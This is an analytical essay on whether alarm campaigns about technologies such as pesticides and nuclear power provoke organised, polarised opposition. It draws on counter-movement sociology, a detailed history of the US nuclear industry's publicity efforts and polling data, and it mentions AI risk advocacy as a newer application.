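# Whether alarm campaigns about a technology provoke polarised counter-movements

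## What a counter-movement is and how to tell whether a campaign caused it

An alarm campaign is a sustained public effort to warn that a technology is dangerous. The term applies whether or not the warning was right. Campaigners have run them against pesticides, nuclear power and genetically modified crops. A common claim is that if the warning is loud enough, people who would otherwise have paid no attention will organise against it, and public opinion will then split into two hostile camps.

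Campaigners care about the claim because, if it is true, a group that might have won a rule by talking quietly to officials could lose it by drawing public attention to the issue. Their critics care because they can use the claim to argue for toning a campaign down without disputing the danger itself. The claim's newest application is to AI risk advocacy, which means public campaigning for limits on AI because advanced systems might cause catastrophe, including loss of human control or human extinction. AI risk advocacy has a short record, so much of the argument rests on analogies with older technologies. Those analogies are only as good as the evidence that the earlier campaigns caused the opposition they met.

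### Opposition, average opinion and the party gap

The claim that alarm campaigns provoke polarised counter-movements conflates three outcomes that can occur separately. The first is a counter-movement, which is organised collective action that forms in response to a movement and makes contrary claims. The second is a shift in average opinion, so that more or fewer people overall share the campaign's concern. The third is polarisation, for which the simplest measure is the party gap, the difference between the shares of two parties' supporters who hold a view. This measure is crude because it shows only how far apart the two sides are on one question, not how much they dislike each other.

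Backlash is a hostile reaction to a campaign, whether in people's opinions or through organised opposition, that would not have occurred without the campaign. Hostility that would have arisen anyway doesn't count, however angry it is.

An imaginary country has two parties of equal size. Before a campaign begins, 40% of each party's supporters say a certain technology worries them. Here are two things that might happen afterwards.

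| | Party A | Party B | Average | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| Concern spreads evenly | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Concern divides by party | 70% | 35% | 52.5% | 35 points |

The averages are (60 + 60) / 2 = 60 and (70 + 35) / 2 = 52.5, and the gaps are 60 − 60 = 0 and 70 − 35 = 35. Average concern rose both times, by 20 points and by 12.5. In the 70/35 outcome, 30 of the 35 points in the gap come from Party A's supporters growing more worried, and only 5 from Party B's growing less worried. That outcome looks very bad by the party gap, even though hardly anybody turned against the warning. A gap can also open while both parties grow more worried, as it would at 70% and 45%.

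The table also doesn't show whether either country has organised opposition. Firms might found a well-funded lobby in the 60/60 country because concern there had spread to voters of every kind, while no one founded one in the 70/35 country.

### What counts as a counter-movement

Sociologists began studying counter-movements in the 1970s and 1980s, when opposition to the reform movements of the preceding period grew more intense, according to *Kontrahnutí v perspektivách sociologie sociálních hnutí* (Vidomus, 2011), a Czech review of the field. Many of the classic cases therefore concern abortion, civil rights and gay rights, and some of the theory may not apply to technologies such as nuclear reactors or genetically modified seeds.

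Scholars have also disagreed about what a counter-movement opposes. According to Simin Fadaee's theoretical chapter in Derichs and Fennert's *Women's Movements and Countermovements* (2014), Tahi Mottl's *The Analysis of Countermovements* (1980) defines it as a movement that opposes a social change, whether or not another movement is behind the change. Fadaee prefers an older definition, under which a counter-movement is a social movement that mobilises against another social movement. The sociologist Mayer Zald combined the two ideas in *Macro Issues in the Theory of Social Movements* (1979), defining a counter-movement as a set of preferences against the changes a movement wants, which arises in response to that movement.

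The choice of definition determines what is left to find out. If opposing a change is enough, a group can be a counter-movement even if no campaign provoked it. If the group must also be responding to a movement, anyone who calls it a counter-movement has already answered part of the causal question, but only part. Suppose several firms set up a joint committee to rebut a campaign, but would have fought the new rules in some other way if there had been no campaign. The committee is a response to the campaign, so it belongs to a counter-movement. Whether the campaign caused a backlash depends on whether the firms would have done less without it.

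Definitions also differ on who can belong to a counter-movement. Fadaee requires that the opponents themselves form a social movement, which rules out mobs and one-off protests. David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg, two American sociologists, use a broader description, quoted in *Environmental Countermovements* (Brulle and Aronczyk, 2019). They describe networks of people and organisations that share a movement's objects of concern, make competing claims on the state, and vie with it for media and public attention. Brulle and Aronczyk apply this to American opponents of climate policy, a loose collection of corporations, trade associations, think tanks, foundations and public relations firms. The broader description seems more useful for disputes about technology, since the people with most to lose at the start often work for the companies that make the technology. It covers opposition organised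 by firms, by hired organisers, or by neighbours and workmates.

### When counter-movements form

Meyer and Staggenborg, in *Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity* (1996), proposed three conditions for the rise of a counter-movement: the original movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten the interests of some group, and political allies are available to help the opposition organise. Fadaee's chapter in Derichs and Fennert sets out these conditions.

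Much of this was already in the literature. The condition about threatened interests is close to Mottl's idea of resistance to change. In 1987 Zald and Bert Useem argued that any movement that is visible and has an impact creates the conditions for opponents to mobilise. By attacking established interests and raising other people's costs, its members create grievances that opposing organisers can use. They also show observers, including opponents, that collective action can get results.

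Zald had earlier described how the threat works. A movement's progress makes its opponents more likely to lose something they value unless they act, and it gives them something definite to act against. People who vaguely dislike a trend often fail to organise because nothing they could do seems likely to make much difference, but opposing a specific bill or ballot measure does seem likely to.

A case from Florida illustrates the conditions. By the end of 1975, more than two dozen American cities and counties had passed ordinances protecting gay people from discrimination, according to Fetner's 2001 article *Working Anita Bryant*. When Dade County adopted one, Anita Bryant, a minor celebrity and corporate spokesperson who lived there, founded Save Our Children in 1977 to repeal it. Her group collected enough signatures for a vote and won easily. The gay rights movement had succeeded visibly,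 and its success threatened religious and traditional values, though not anybody's income. The condition about allies fits less well. Bryant could draw on religious conservatives who were already active on other questions, but one prominent politician, the California state senator John Briggs, joined the cause only after her victory inspired him, which suggests that a counter-movement's success can attract allies as well as result from their support.

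Meyer and Staggenborg also argue that opposition is more likely to last if the opponents can portray the dispute as part of a larger division over values. That is much easier with climate policy than with the permitted residue of one pesticide because, Brulle and Aronczyk write, many American conservatives regard climate policy as a licence for wholesale government intervention in the economy.

### Why opposition is not a sign of failure

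The conditions imply that successful campaigns should meet more opposition than unsuccessful ones. As Fadaee points out, a movement that seems unlikely to reach its goals threatens nobody, so nobody bothers to fight it. A movement can provoke opposition before it has won anything, because favourable press coverage or a place on the parliamentary agenda is enough to alert opponents.

The existence of a counter-movement therefore doesn't show that a campaign failed. If anything, it is weak evidence that the campaign was making progress. A list of famous campaigns is also a biased sample. It will contain mostly opposed campaigns, because most of those that never attracted an opponent have been forgotten.

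Rachel Carson's 1962 book *Silent Spring* warned that DDT and other pesticides were harming animals, plants and people. The chemical industry and its trade association responded with a massive publicity campaign to cast doubt on her methods and findings. According to Brulle and Aronczyk, that campaign failed, and the US authorities eventually banned DDT and passed many environmental rules. The amount of industry publicity in 1963 was therefore a poor guide to whether Carson's book had been a mistake.

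Still, industrialists learned from the same episode that managing public opinion on the environment was worth the money. E. Bruce Harrison, who had helped to run the industry's response, opened a specialist environmental public relations firm in Washington in 1973 and assembled a coalition of contractors, corporations and labour unions to resist some kinds of environmental control. By 1992 his firm claimed to represent more than eighty of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. A campaign can win its own dispute and leave better-equipped opponents for the next one, so it is hard to choose how long a period to measure.

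Once a movement and a counter-movement both exist, each changes the other's situation. Zald compared them to nations at war. Each has its own resources and is stronger on some battlefields than on others, and a defeat on one moves the fighting elsewhere. For example, when American opponents of abortion lost in the Supreme Court, they turned to the use of federal funds. Zald also listed limits to the comparison: neither side is a unified body, both may fight with persuasion alone, and the state can step in as arbitrator. Officials can also change sides. During the civil rights struggle in the American South, local elites at first encouraged the white citizens' councils that resisted desegregation, but later distanced themselves as their own views and the law changed.

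Zald also drew on James Coleman's 1957 study of community conflict, which held that a new dispute widens divisions in a town and that mobilisation on one side creates the conditions for mobilisation on the other. Zald found this idea of a spiral attractive but too simple, because one side's strength sometimes leaves the other side hopeless and its people give up. Opposition might then be weak against a feeble campaign, strong against a promising one, and weak again against one that looks unstoppable.

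### Four tests of cause

Suppose that a campaign has run and that opponents have appeared. Four checks, taken in order, help to establish whether one caused the other.

If a campaign caused the opposition, the opposition should come later. In the case of climate change, Brulle and Aronczyk trace the opposition to roots much older than June 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Congress that the greenhouse effect was already changing the climate. The American Petroleum Institute had begun a two-million-dollar goodwill campaign in 1946, with 13 field units across the country and an annual "Oil Progress Week". Western ranchers and miners had rebelled against federal land rules between 1979 and 1983, and by 1988 their successors in the Wise Use movement, a coalition for property rights and against environmental restrictions, had some 200 member groups. The opposition can look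 like a reaction to Hansen's testimony because in 1989 the George C. Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank, issued the first report in a programme meant to promote uncertainty about climate science.

Zald's idea of a latent counter-movement helps to show what a campaign caused. Beliefs against abortion were well established long before anyone campaigned to legalise it, and the campaign's success turned those beliefs into active opposition. One therefore has to ask separately when the opponents came to hold their views, when they organised, and when they took up this issue, because a campaign may have caused only the last. Relying on timing can also lead one to miss a campaign's effect, because a well-informed company may prepare its defence before the public campaign has properly begun.

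If opponents are reacting to a campaign, they should address its claims. The chemical industry's attack on Carson's findings easily passes this test, but the oil industry's advertisements about the benefits of oil fail it, or at least don't clearly pass.

Fetner shows how to check this well, although she studied how a counter-movement influenced the movement it opposed, rather than the reverse. She collected 128 flyers, newsletters, press releases and similar documents from lesbian and gay organisations, 58 from 1971 to 1976, before Bryant's campaign, and 70 from 1977 to 1981. She then compared their language, tone and framing between the two periods. All three changed in documents about gay rights ordinances, which Bryant's side was attacking. She found no similar change in documents about police harassment or media portrayals, on which the antigay activists had been silent. Comparing issues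 makes the design strong, because if the whole movement had simply been changing its style in the late 1970s, the change should have shown up on every issue. The evidence is limited by the small number of documents on the other issues, with 17 on the police and 12 on the media, compared with 99 on rights.

**If a campaign causes its opposition, more campaigning should bring more opposition**, across places or over time. *Movement-Countermovement Dynamics and Mobilizing the Electorate*, a study of Senate voting in the 2010 US midterm elections, found that Democratic voting rose most in counties with many rallies by the Tea Party, a populist anti-government movement on the American right. The study's explanation is that rallies are a sign that the movement might win, and organisations on the other side present that prospect to voters as a threat. The correlation fits this explanation, but it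 would also appear if activists of every kind were busiest where politics was already heated.

An experiment can avoid that difficulty, and one in Germany did not find the effect. Hager, Hensel and colleagues, in *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, approached supporters of a right-leaning and a left-leaning movement ahead of two protests that were due to meet counter-protests. The supporters saw either low or high official estimates of the turnout on each side. The estimate for the opposing side had no effect on their intention to protest. A higher estimate for their own side made supporters on the left more willing to go and those on the right less willing. This counts against any simple rule that a stronger opponent brings more people out. But the evidence is narrow, because everyone in the study already faced a counter-protest, and intending to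 join one demonstration is very different from founding an organisation and funding it for ten years.

Whether there was backlash depends on **what would have happened without the campaign**, and the other three tests are mostly ways of estimating this. In the invented country, concern among Party B's supporters fell from 40% to 35%. The same polls could reflect a campaign that raised concern or one that lowered it. If Party B's leaders had taken up the technology for their own reasons, and concern would have fallen to 30% without the campaign, then the campaign raised it by 5 points. If concern would have stayed at 40%, the campaign lowered it by 5 points. If bad news about the technology would otherwise have raised concern to 50%, the campaign lowered it by 15.

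Nobody can observe what would have happened without a campaign, so researchers have to estimate it indirectly. They can randomly assign who sees a message, compare similar places with and without a campaign, or check how hard the same opponents fought other rules that no campaigner had mentioned. Random assignment is the most reliable method, but it only works for studying individual reactions, because researchers can't in practice assign alarm campaigns to countries at random.

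### Rival causes

The most common rival explanation is ordinary commercial lobbying. Firms resist costly rules whether or not there is a public outcry, and American corporations built permanent operations to do this between the 1970s and the 1990s. Brulle and Aronczyk describe these operations as designed to anticipate policy issues as well as manage them. If a company's spending follows the progress of bills rather than the volume of protest, lobbying is the better explanation. In practice, the two explanations are hard to distinguish because successful campaigns lead to bills.

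Accidents are even harder to allow for because they can strengthen both sides at once. Laschever and Meyer (2021), in *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements*, followed 26 American gun control groups and 29 gun rights groups from 1945 to 2015. They found that both sides grew during policy fights and after incidents that drew sudden attention to the issue. Someone looking only at membership could easily conclude that each side was provoking the other, when both were partly responding to the same news. Gun rights groups, which had steadier income, also kept growing for longer, so the eventual size of an opposition may depend more on its finances than on anything the campaigners did.

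Party realignment can widen a partisan gap without a campaign, because parties change their positions on many questions together and supporters often follow their politicians' signals. The American conservative movement had been organising against regulation since the 1950s and gained access to power with Ronald Reagan's election, years before Hansen testified. Nearly 100 conservative think tanks later added opposing climate action to their work. A climate campaign gave them a new subject, but the movement already had donors, staff and a general hostility to regulation. It helps to check whether the parties also drew apart at the same time on questions where nobody had been sounding an alarm.

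The spread of the technology can also drive both the campaign and the opposition to it. As more people use the technology every day or earn a living from it, more of them have something to lose from limits on it, and campaigners have more to warn about. The two sides can therefore grow together for years, with the campaign starting first and each side answering the other's claims, even if the campaign did not cause the opposition. Comparing countries may help to tell. If the technology's defenders organise just as strongly where it spread without a campaign, the campaign was probably not the cause.

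## How the US nuclear industry built a pro-nuclear movement

For its first two decades, the American nuclear industry had little need for public supporters. One federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and licensed reactors, and one joint committee of Congress handled most of the legislation. Executives could take their requests to a small number of officials, most of whom already agreed with them. Residents had fought individual plants since the early 1960s, including a reactor planned for Bodega Bay in California, but in the 1970s the opponents became a national movement. They warned about accidents, radioactive waste and low-level radiation, first at licensing hearings and in the press, and later at construction sites. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission and gave licensing to a new body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

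Most officials remained sympathetic to nuclear power. Cohen and Lichter's *Nuclear Power* (1983) reported a survey sent in October 1980 to 472 of the people they judged most important in making or influencing American nuclear policy, of whom 274 replied. Among outside experts, 95% supported nuclear power and 69% wanted to develop it rapidly. Almost no one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission thought the risks unacceptable. All twelve leaders of environmental and anti-nuclear groups who replied wanted to halt development, and two-thirds also wanted to dismantle the existing plants. Public opinion and regulation had nevertheless both moved towards the position of these groups.

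Cohen and Lichter inferred that the activists had acquired "a kind of veto power". Two trends moving in the same direction are weak evidence for this, since the survey asked people for their opinions, not why utilities had cancelled plants. The survey is better evidence that the industry was losing the public, even though it had the support of experts, bankers and regulators. Only 15% of the industry's leaders thought the general public should have great influence over nuclear development, compared with 55% of the activists, which was awkward for anyone who hoped to win the public back.

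Bert Useem and Mayer Zald interviewed 58 pro-nuclear activists in 1979 and 1980 for *From Pressure Group to Social Movement* (1982), their study of what the industry and its supporters did next. A pressure group employs specialists to deal with officials, while a social movement needs people who will turn up, write letters and argue with their neighbours. In August 1979 Zald still thought the pro-nuclear side looked more like a pressure group, with one or two large associations at its head. Its opponents had marched on Washington, and he found it hard to imagine the pro-nuclear side doing the same, despite its far greater technical expertise.

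### Neighbours and workmates

Some pro-nuclear groups did begin with members of the public. Useem and Zald call this community mobilisation, in which a campaign grows through friendship, kinship or workplace ties among people who see their own interests at stake. One of their cases is a group of housewives called New Hampshire Voice of Energy. A utility was building the Seabrook nuclear plant in the state, and in 1977 the group held a rally that drew more than 3,000 people, a sizeable crowd for a state with a population of less than a million.

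Seabrook was by then a national target. In the same year the Clamshell Alliance, a New England protest group, tried to occupy the site. Gary Downey's *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity* (1986) describes how the protesters' two weeks in detention made the group famous for nonviolent civil disobedience and consensus decision-making. A local family that wanted the plant for the wages, tax revenue or electricity now had a visible opponent and some reason to think the utility might never finish building it. This fits Zald's account of how a threat mobilises people.

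Engineers in Massachusetts formed a Voice of Energy group, and their managers discouraged them. This would be surprising if the companies had secretly been running the citizen groups. A manager might well prefer staff to keep quiet, because an engineer who speaks in public can embarrass the firm or attract protesters, and many listeners will assume he speaks for the company. The engineers also had more to lose than their employers in one respect, because someone who has spent fifteen years learning to design reactors can't change fields as easily as a large corporation can move its capital.

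The engineers presumably supported nuclear power before they heard of the Clamshell Alliance. The protests may have led them to support it publicly, which is a smaller effect than changing their minds.

### The industry's own campaigners

The industry created other groups directly. Useem and Zald call this establishment mobilisation, in which existing institutions such as firms and trade associations create, fund and staff a campaign. Their clearest case is the Committee for Energy Awareness, which was funded with trade association money. It sent a "Truth Squad" to follow the actress Jane Fonda and the activist Tom Hayden around the country. Fonda had just starred in *The China Syndrome*, a 1979 film about safety failures at a nuclear plant. The two were speaking at universities that autumn, and Iowa State University's *Economic Democracy* (1979) lists their appearance there on 21 October.

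Similar work had been going on for several years. In November 1975 the Atomic Industrial Forum, the nuclear trade association, took a group of women journalists to see the reactors under construction at Salem, New Jersey, according to Pacifica Radio Archives. The trip didn't lead to uncritical coverage from the radio station WBAI, whose reporter made a programme that also covered waste, the hazards of uranium mining and the economics of nuclear power. Nuclear Energy Women, another establishment effort, was also aimed at women, who polls repeatedly found were more opposed to nuclear power than men.

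Westinghouse, a major builder of reactors, ran its own programmes. Time reported that speakers from one of them, Campus America, toured half a dozen Wisconsin colleges in a week. The three men and one woman were Westinghouse engineers and scientists who had volunteered, and the company paid only their travelling expenses.

Professional societies also joined in. In May 1976 the American Nuclear Society mailed short "Energy Awareness" films to about 300 television stations, which showed them free as public service announcements. Nuclear News' *Cue ominous chords and fade in from black* repeats the society's estimate that some 83 million people saw them in three months, in airtime worth about $90,000. That seems a very large audience for so little airtime, and the estimate may count viewings rather than viewers. The society sent a new set of films to at least 900 stations over the next two years.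 The narrator warned that the world was hungry for energy and that Americans could end up in the dark if the country failed to move ahead.

Useem and Zald distinguish these efforts from entrepreneurial mobilisation, in which professional organisers from outside the industry run the campaign and members do little more than give money or sign their names. Their examples are the Energy Research Group and Americans for Nuclear Energy. Such organisers don't need a nearby plant or a trade association's approval, only enough people who will answer a mailed appeal. However, they can't rely on a list of donors to fill a meeting in New Hampshire. An alarm campaign may help its opponents most directly by making these appeals more effective. It makes a technical subject familiar to people who would otherwise have thrown the letter away, and it gives the organisers a villain to write about.

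### The legitimacy problem

The company campaigns had money, staff and experts, but anyone could point out that the companies were paying for them. Housewives and off-duty engineers were much harder to dismiss, but they had no budget for advertisements, research or travel. Useem and Zald describe this as a problem of legitimacy, meaning whether outsiders accept a group's claim to speak on a question.

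In 1975 the Atomic Industrial Forum invited David Comey of Friends of the Earth, an opponent of nuclear power, to explain how the industry could become more credible. Donella Meadows (1987), an environmental scientist who attacked the industry in her newspaper column, recounts his answer. He told the executives to admit that low-level radiation can cause cancer and that nobody had ever done some of the important safety research, to publish the full costs of nuclear electricity, and to explain why they had failed to reprocess spent fuel. He predicted that they would never do any of it. One reason not to was that opponents could have quoted each admission at the next licensing hearing.

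The industry had less trouble finding more sympathetic messengers. Westinghouse's volunteers were young and casually dressed, and they could say that nobody paid them to give the talks, although Westinghouse did pay their salaries. Nuclear Energy Women could provide women to speak to other women. The Committee for Energy Awareness had a name that mentioned neither nuclear power nor the industry, and its members included the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, which represented people with jobs at stake rather than dividends.

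The citizen groups, in turn, needed money and technical information, and the companies were the obvious source of both. But money from a utility weakened the independence that made a citizen group worth supporting. A secret donation let the group keep looking independent until somebody found out, and then it could do more harm than an open one. There doesn't seem to be a stable solution, because a movement can combine rich organisations with credible ones only as long as the public doesn't look closely at how they are connected.

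Anti-nuclear groups were also poor, but few of their members stood to make money if a plant closed, so they had less to hide when a foundation or a film star helped them.

### Going after the opponents

The movement also tried to make campaigning harder for the people giving the warnings. The Truth Squad is the clearest example, because Fonda and Hayden could no longer count on the local press reporting only their side. It at least worked by argument, and the audience heard both sides.

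The industry also put pressure on those who gave critics of nuclear power a platform. *Classic Revisited*, from the War Resisters League, a pacifist organisation, describes two examples from the weeks around the release of *The China Syndrome*. General Electric, the country's largest producer of power equipment, withdrew its sponsorship of a Barbara Walters television special because Fonda talked about the film on it. The Atomic Industrial Forum bombarded film critics with pro-nuclear press kits. Both efforts were under way by early March 1979.

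The dispute over nuclear power became more personal after a reactor core partly melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Some weeks later the physicist Edward Teller, who had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb, had a heart attack at the age of 71 after a period of working 20 hours a day. The New Zealand newspaper Press reported his explanation in *'Jane Fonda caused my heart attack'* (1979). He suggested that he was the only person whose health the reactor had affected, then corrected himself and said that Fonda was to blame, because reactors were not dangerous. The joke shifted attention from reactor safety to Fonda, an actress whom many Americans already disliked for opposing the Vietnam War.

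Pro-nuclear activists also took the Clamshell Alliance to court. The alliance declined over the next few years, but the lawsuit may not have been the cause. Downey's ethnographic research on the group found sharp internal disagreements over consensus and nonviolence, the practices that had made it famous in 1977. Because the alliance needed everyone's agreement to act, disagreements over tactics would probably have weakened it even without a lawsuit.

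### Advertising in the 1980s

The largest and longest-lasting part of the effort was national advertising. According to *How to Make Advertising about Nuclear Energy Effective* (Bisconti, 2021), faulty communications about Three Mile Island convinced industry leaders to pay for a major public programme. For this they set up what became the US Council for Energy Awareness (still called a committee in 1987) and chose an engineer, Harold Finger, to lead it. Bisconti joined in 1983 to run its research, so she knows the later programme at first hand and its origins from colleagues.

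The council began advertising regularly that year, according to Aduss and Bisconti's *Advertising as a communications tool*, a 1990 article in the International Atomic Energy Agency's bulletin. It bought space on national television, in magazines such as *Time* and *The Economist*, and in the main newspapers of New York and Washington. By 1990 its advertisements were reaching about 160 million Americans an average of ten times a year. At that rate, the campaign had to rely on repetition over years. Its intended audience was narrower, mainly people who shape opinions and decisions.

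The advertisements focused on foreign oil. One commercial compared the rise and fall of oil prices and supplies to a roller coaster, and presented coal and nuclear energy as the alternative. Another showed money bags dropping onto a desert to represent the billion dollars a week the country was spending on imported oil. Critics answered that reactors and coal plants make electricity, whereas oil mostly runs vehicles, and that nearly half of the uranium in American reactors was imported. After a complaint about inaccuracies, the networks ABC and NBC stopped showing the money-bag commercial until the committee replied.

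The complaint came from the Safe Energy Communication Council, which several environmental groups had founded to rebut the industry's advertising. In this small example, the process ran in reverse, and a pro-nuclear campaign produced an organised anti-nuclear response. The cause is unusually easy to establish because the council would have had nothing to do without the advertisements.

Meadows put the industry committee's annual budget at $17 million in 1987 and the environmental council's at $120,000, a ratio of about 142 to 1. Finger's pay and benefits in 1985 came to $308,145, more than two and a half times the budget of the council, which was complaining about him. The ratio exaggerates the imbalance between the two sides, because the council was one small office whose parent organisations had their own money and members. But nobody on the anti-nuclear side could buy national television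 time on anything close to the committee's scale.

The money came from reactor builders such as Westinghouse and General Electric, from banks that had lent to the industry, and above all from electric utilities. Meadows lists five utilities' contributions for 1984, totalling just over $3 million. Carolina Power and Light gave the most, $880,004, and Public Service Company of New Hampshire, which was building Seabrook, gave the least, $283,534. Seven years after housewives rallied for nuclear power in New Hampshire, the local utility was also paying for national publicity.

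Taking money from utilities brought the legitimacy problem back, because utilities were regulated monopolies and a federal requirement forbade them to charge customers for this sort of publicity. The anti-nuclear council raised the question in Congress of whether customers were paying. Nobody could prove that they were, because the industry committee kept its finances secret, but more than 60 utilities left the committee after the question came up. Raising it was probably the most effective thing the committee's opponents did against it.

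The organisation survived the departures. Meadows (1993) puts its annual budget at $21 million by the start of that year, about 24% more than in 1987. That roughly matched inflation, so the budget had stayed about level in real terms. She also reports that the organisation had spent most of its advertising on men, with spots during football games and the World Series, and had only recently worked out how to approach women. If so, the industry had spent little of its main advertising budget on women, the audience that the Atomic Industrial Forum was trying to win over in 1975.

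It is hard to say whether the advertising worked. The best evidence that it did concerns the explosion at the Chernobyl reactor in the Soviet Union in April 1986. Aduss and Bisconti report that researchers surveyed the same people before and after the accident, and that those who remembered seeing the council's earlier advertisements were much less affected by it. Surveying the same people twice is a good design, but nobody had assigned the advertisements at random. People who remembered them may already have been interested in nuclear energy and confident about it, and would have been calmer about Chernobyl anyway. Aduss and Bisconti also worked for the council, and their article was partly a case for its methods.

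Within ten days of the Chernobyl accident, the committee had advertisements in major newspapers arguing that the same thing couldn't happen in America. Their main point was that American reactors had containment structures and the Soviet one did not. The environmental council disputed this. (Chernobyl had partial confinement, but lacked the full containment building usual in Western plants.) The council also pointed out that eight American reactors of the Three Mile Island design were still running without safety changes that regulators had ordered. Meadows thought the advertisements misleading, but conceded that polls showed most Americans had come to believe that Soviet reactors were inherently inferior and that a Chernobyl couldn't happen at home. In her words, the committee "won that one". But Americans might have reached the same view of Soviet engineering without the advertisements.

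### How much of this the warnings caused

Useem and Zald attribute the pro-nuclear side's change from pressure group to movement "in part" to the anti-nuclear movement. That qualification seems right, but the anti-nuclear movement's influence probably differs a great deal between a rally in New Hampshire and a television campaign about oil.

The order of events mostly fits the idea that protest provoked the counter-movement. Residents were fighting reactors more than ten years before the industry took journalists to Salem or sent films to television stations, and the press kits about *The China Syndrome* went out before Three Mile Island. But the big spending came later, and Bisconti attributes it to the accident and the industry's poor handling of the news, not to the protesters. Useem and Zald interviewed people who had joined the movement, but the interviews can't settle whether protest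 was the cause. They took place in the two years when the accident was on most people's minds, and an activist asked why he joined may well prefer to talk about the other side's exaggerations than about his employer's commercial interests.

The content of the messages is more revealing. The Truth Squad replied to particular speakers, and the press kits were made to rebut a particular film. Neither would have had an obvious purpose without a campaign to answer. The roller coaster and the money bags were about imported oil, a concern that arose separately from the anti-nuclear campaign, and did not address the warnings about accidents and waste. They may have been a deliberate change of subject, which would make them a kind of response, but they would also have suited an industry that had no critics and merely wanted to sell more electricity.

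The industry's publicity organisation was still spending $17 million a year in 1987, ten years after the Clamshell Alliance's peak, which fits poorly with a simple account in which more campaigning provokes more opposition. Perhaps an organisation with a staff and a research department keeps going after the threat that created it has faded, or perhaps it was by then responding to a different threat. In another column, Meadows (1987) describes its purpose as making sure that existing plants could stay in operation. The Los Angeles Times editorial *New Push for Nuclear Power* (May 1985) described an "aggressive publicity campaign" for lighter licensing and for an assurance that utilities could recover the cost of new plants from their customers, even if the plants turned out to be mistakes.

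The second of those aims suggests a financial motive, and the industry's financial troubles were severe. Time's *Four years after the big scare, nuclear power remains troubled* counted 97 reactors cancelled since 1972, half of them before the Three Mile Island accident and half after. The accident increased the rate of cancellations from about seven a year to about twelve. But utilities had placed their last order in 1978, the year before the accident, and the magazine thought that the industry had barely been progressing even then. At Shoreham, on Long Island, the cost had reached ten times what was originally planned. In Pennsylvania, state regulators got Philadelphia Electric to stop work for 18 months on one of its Limerick reactors after it had spent $3 billion there, according to Time's *Pulling the Nuclear Plug*.

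Demand for electricity was also growing much more slowly than utilities had expected. In the summer of 1982 the country had about 75 gigawatts less generating capacity than utilities had forecast in 1977, a shortfall equal to some 75 large reactors. Utilities also cancelled coal plants, which had faced no alarm campaign of similar size, so those cancellations give a rough idea of what slow demand could do alone. From 1972 to 1983 utilities cancelled over 100 nuclear units, more than twice the number of coal units, so something other than demand was hurting nuclear power in particular. It could have been construction costs, the accident, high interest rates on projects that took ten years to build, or the opponents.

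Those causes are difficult to separate, because opponents hindered the industry partly by raising its costs. Cohen and Lichter noted that regulation had toughened as public concern grew, with more hearings and a more critical tone. A hearing that delays a half-built reactor by a year adds a year's interest to the bill, which the utility records as a cost overrun. The campaign therefore caused some of the overruns. Others came from poor management and from building large, unfamiliar designs, and no one has a clear way to work out how much each contributed.

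Without the anti-nuclear movement, the industry would still have had half-finished plants, shrinking demand and, after March 1979, an accident to explain. It would very probably have advertised, and it would certainly have lobbied over who should pay for the plants. It is much less likely that 3,000 people in New Hampshire would have rallied for a power station if nobody had been trying to stop it.

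## Public opinion on nuclear power and its later defenders

Few Americans ever attended a rally for or against a reactor, but pollsters have asked the public about nuclear power since 1945. The polls give some idea of whether decades of warnings polarised Americans or moved most of them in the same direction.

Some people had doubts about nuclear power long before there was a national movement to encourage them. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, a summary of polls in the Roper Center archives, reports that in 1964, 45% of Americans expected nuclear power to be a benefit to mankind and 28% expected a curse. Supporters still clearly outnumbered opponents in the mid-1970s, though the margin varied by pollster. Harris found three supporters for every opponent, while Cambridge Reports in 1976 found 48% in favour of building more plants and 31% against.

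### Before and after Three Mile Island

Opinion began to shift before the accident of March 1979. By October 1978 Harris's ratio had fallen to two to one, and 56% of people opposed a nuclear plant in their own community, with 35% in favour. This sharply reversed earlier results. These figures come from Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review of more than forty polls. When another pollster asked about a local plant shortly after the accident, the answers had hardly changed. The anti-nuclear movement was growing in the years before 1979, so this early shift is probably the best sign in the American polls that the warnings changed minds, and opinion moved the way the campaigners wanted. The warnings don't explain the whole shift, because the cost of building reactors was also rising.

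Support for building more nuclear plants fell sharply after the accident, then partly recovered. In the Harris series, supporters led opponents by 26 points before the accident and by 1 point straight afterwards. The lead grew back to 19 points by August, as the story left the headlines. It disappeared twice in October and November, around the time a presidential commission published its report on the accident, and stood at 12 points in January 1980. This fits a claim by Alan Mazur, a professor of public affairs quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1994), that opposition to risky technologies rises and falls with the volume of reporting.

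The public showed one sign of dividing, though over the protesters rather than nuclear power itself. In 1978, 44% of people were neutral about the anti-nuclear movement and 21% were unsympathetic. Three months after the accident, the neutral share had fallen by 9 points and the sympathetic share had risen by 4. *Resources* gives the rise in the unsympathetic share as 0.5 points, which may be a misprint for 5. A 5-point rise would account for the rest of the fall in the neutral share and fit the article's remark that the two increases corresponded. If so, the movement gained about as many critics as supporters in a year when events seemed to have proved it right. Many of the new critics may have disliked the protesters without becoming more supportive of nuclear power.

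### Chernobyl, Fukushima and cheap oil

The effect of Chernobyl in 1986 is hard to establish. The sociologist Eugene Rosa reviewed three decades of nuclear polls with Riley Dunlap in 1994. In *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, Rosa (2001) used the Cambridge series from 1974 to 1990 to show that the public supported nuclear power before Three Mile Island, was ambivalent after it, and turned firmly against building more plants after Chernobyl. But IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* reports that Rosa found opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s, alongside the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe, and that Chernobyl had little effect. Perhaps opposition had already risen so far by 1986 that the accident mostly confirmed it. Opposition was clearly high afterwards, at 62% in one poll.

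Poll results also depend heavily on the question asked. In 1994, 57% of Americans told Gallup they favoured using nuclear energy. In 1999, 60% told another pollster they opposed building more plants, and only 26% were in favour. Someone can easily hold both views. In Sweden, which had voted about twenty years earlier to phase out nuclear power, 82% of people in a 1999 poll wanted to keep the existing reactors running, but only a quarter of those people wanted new ones.

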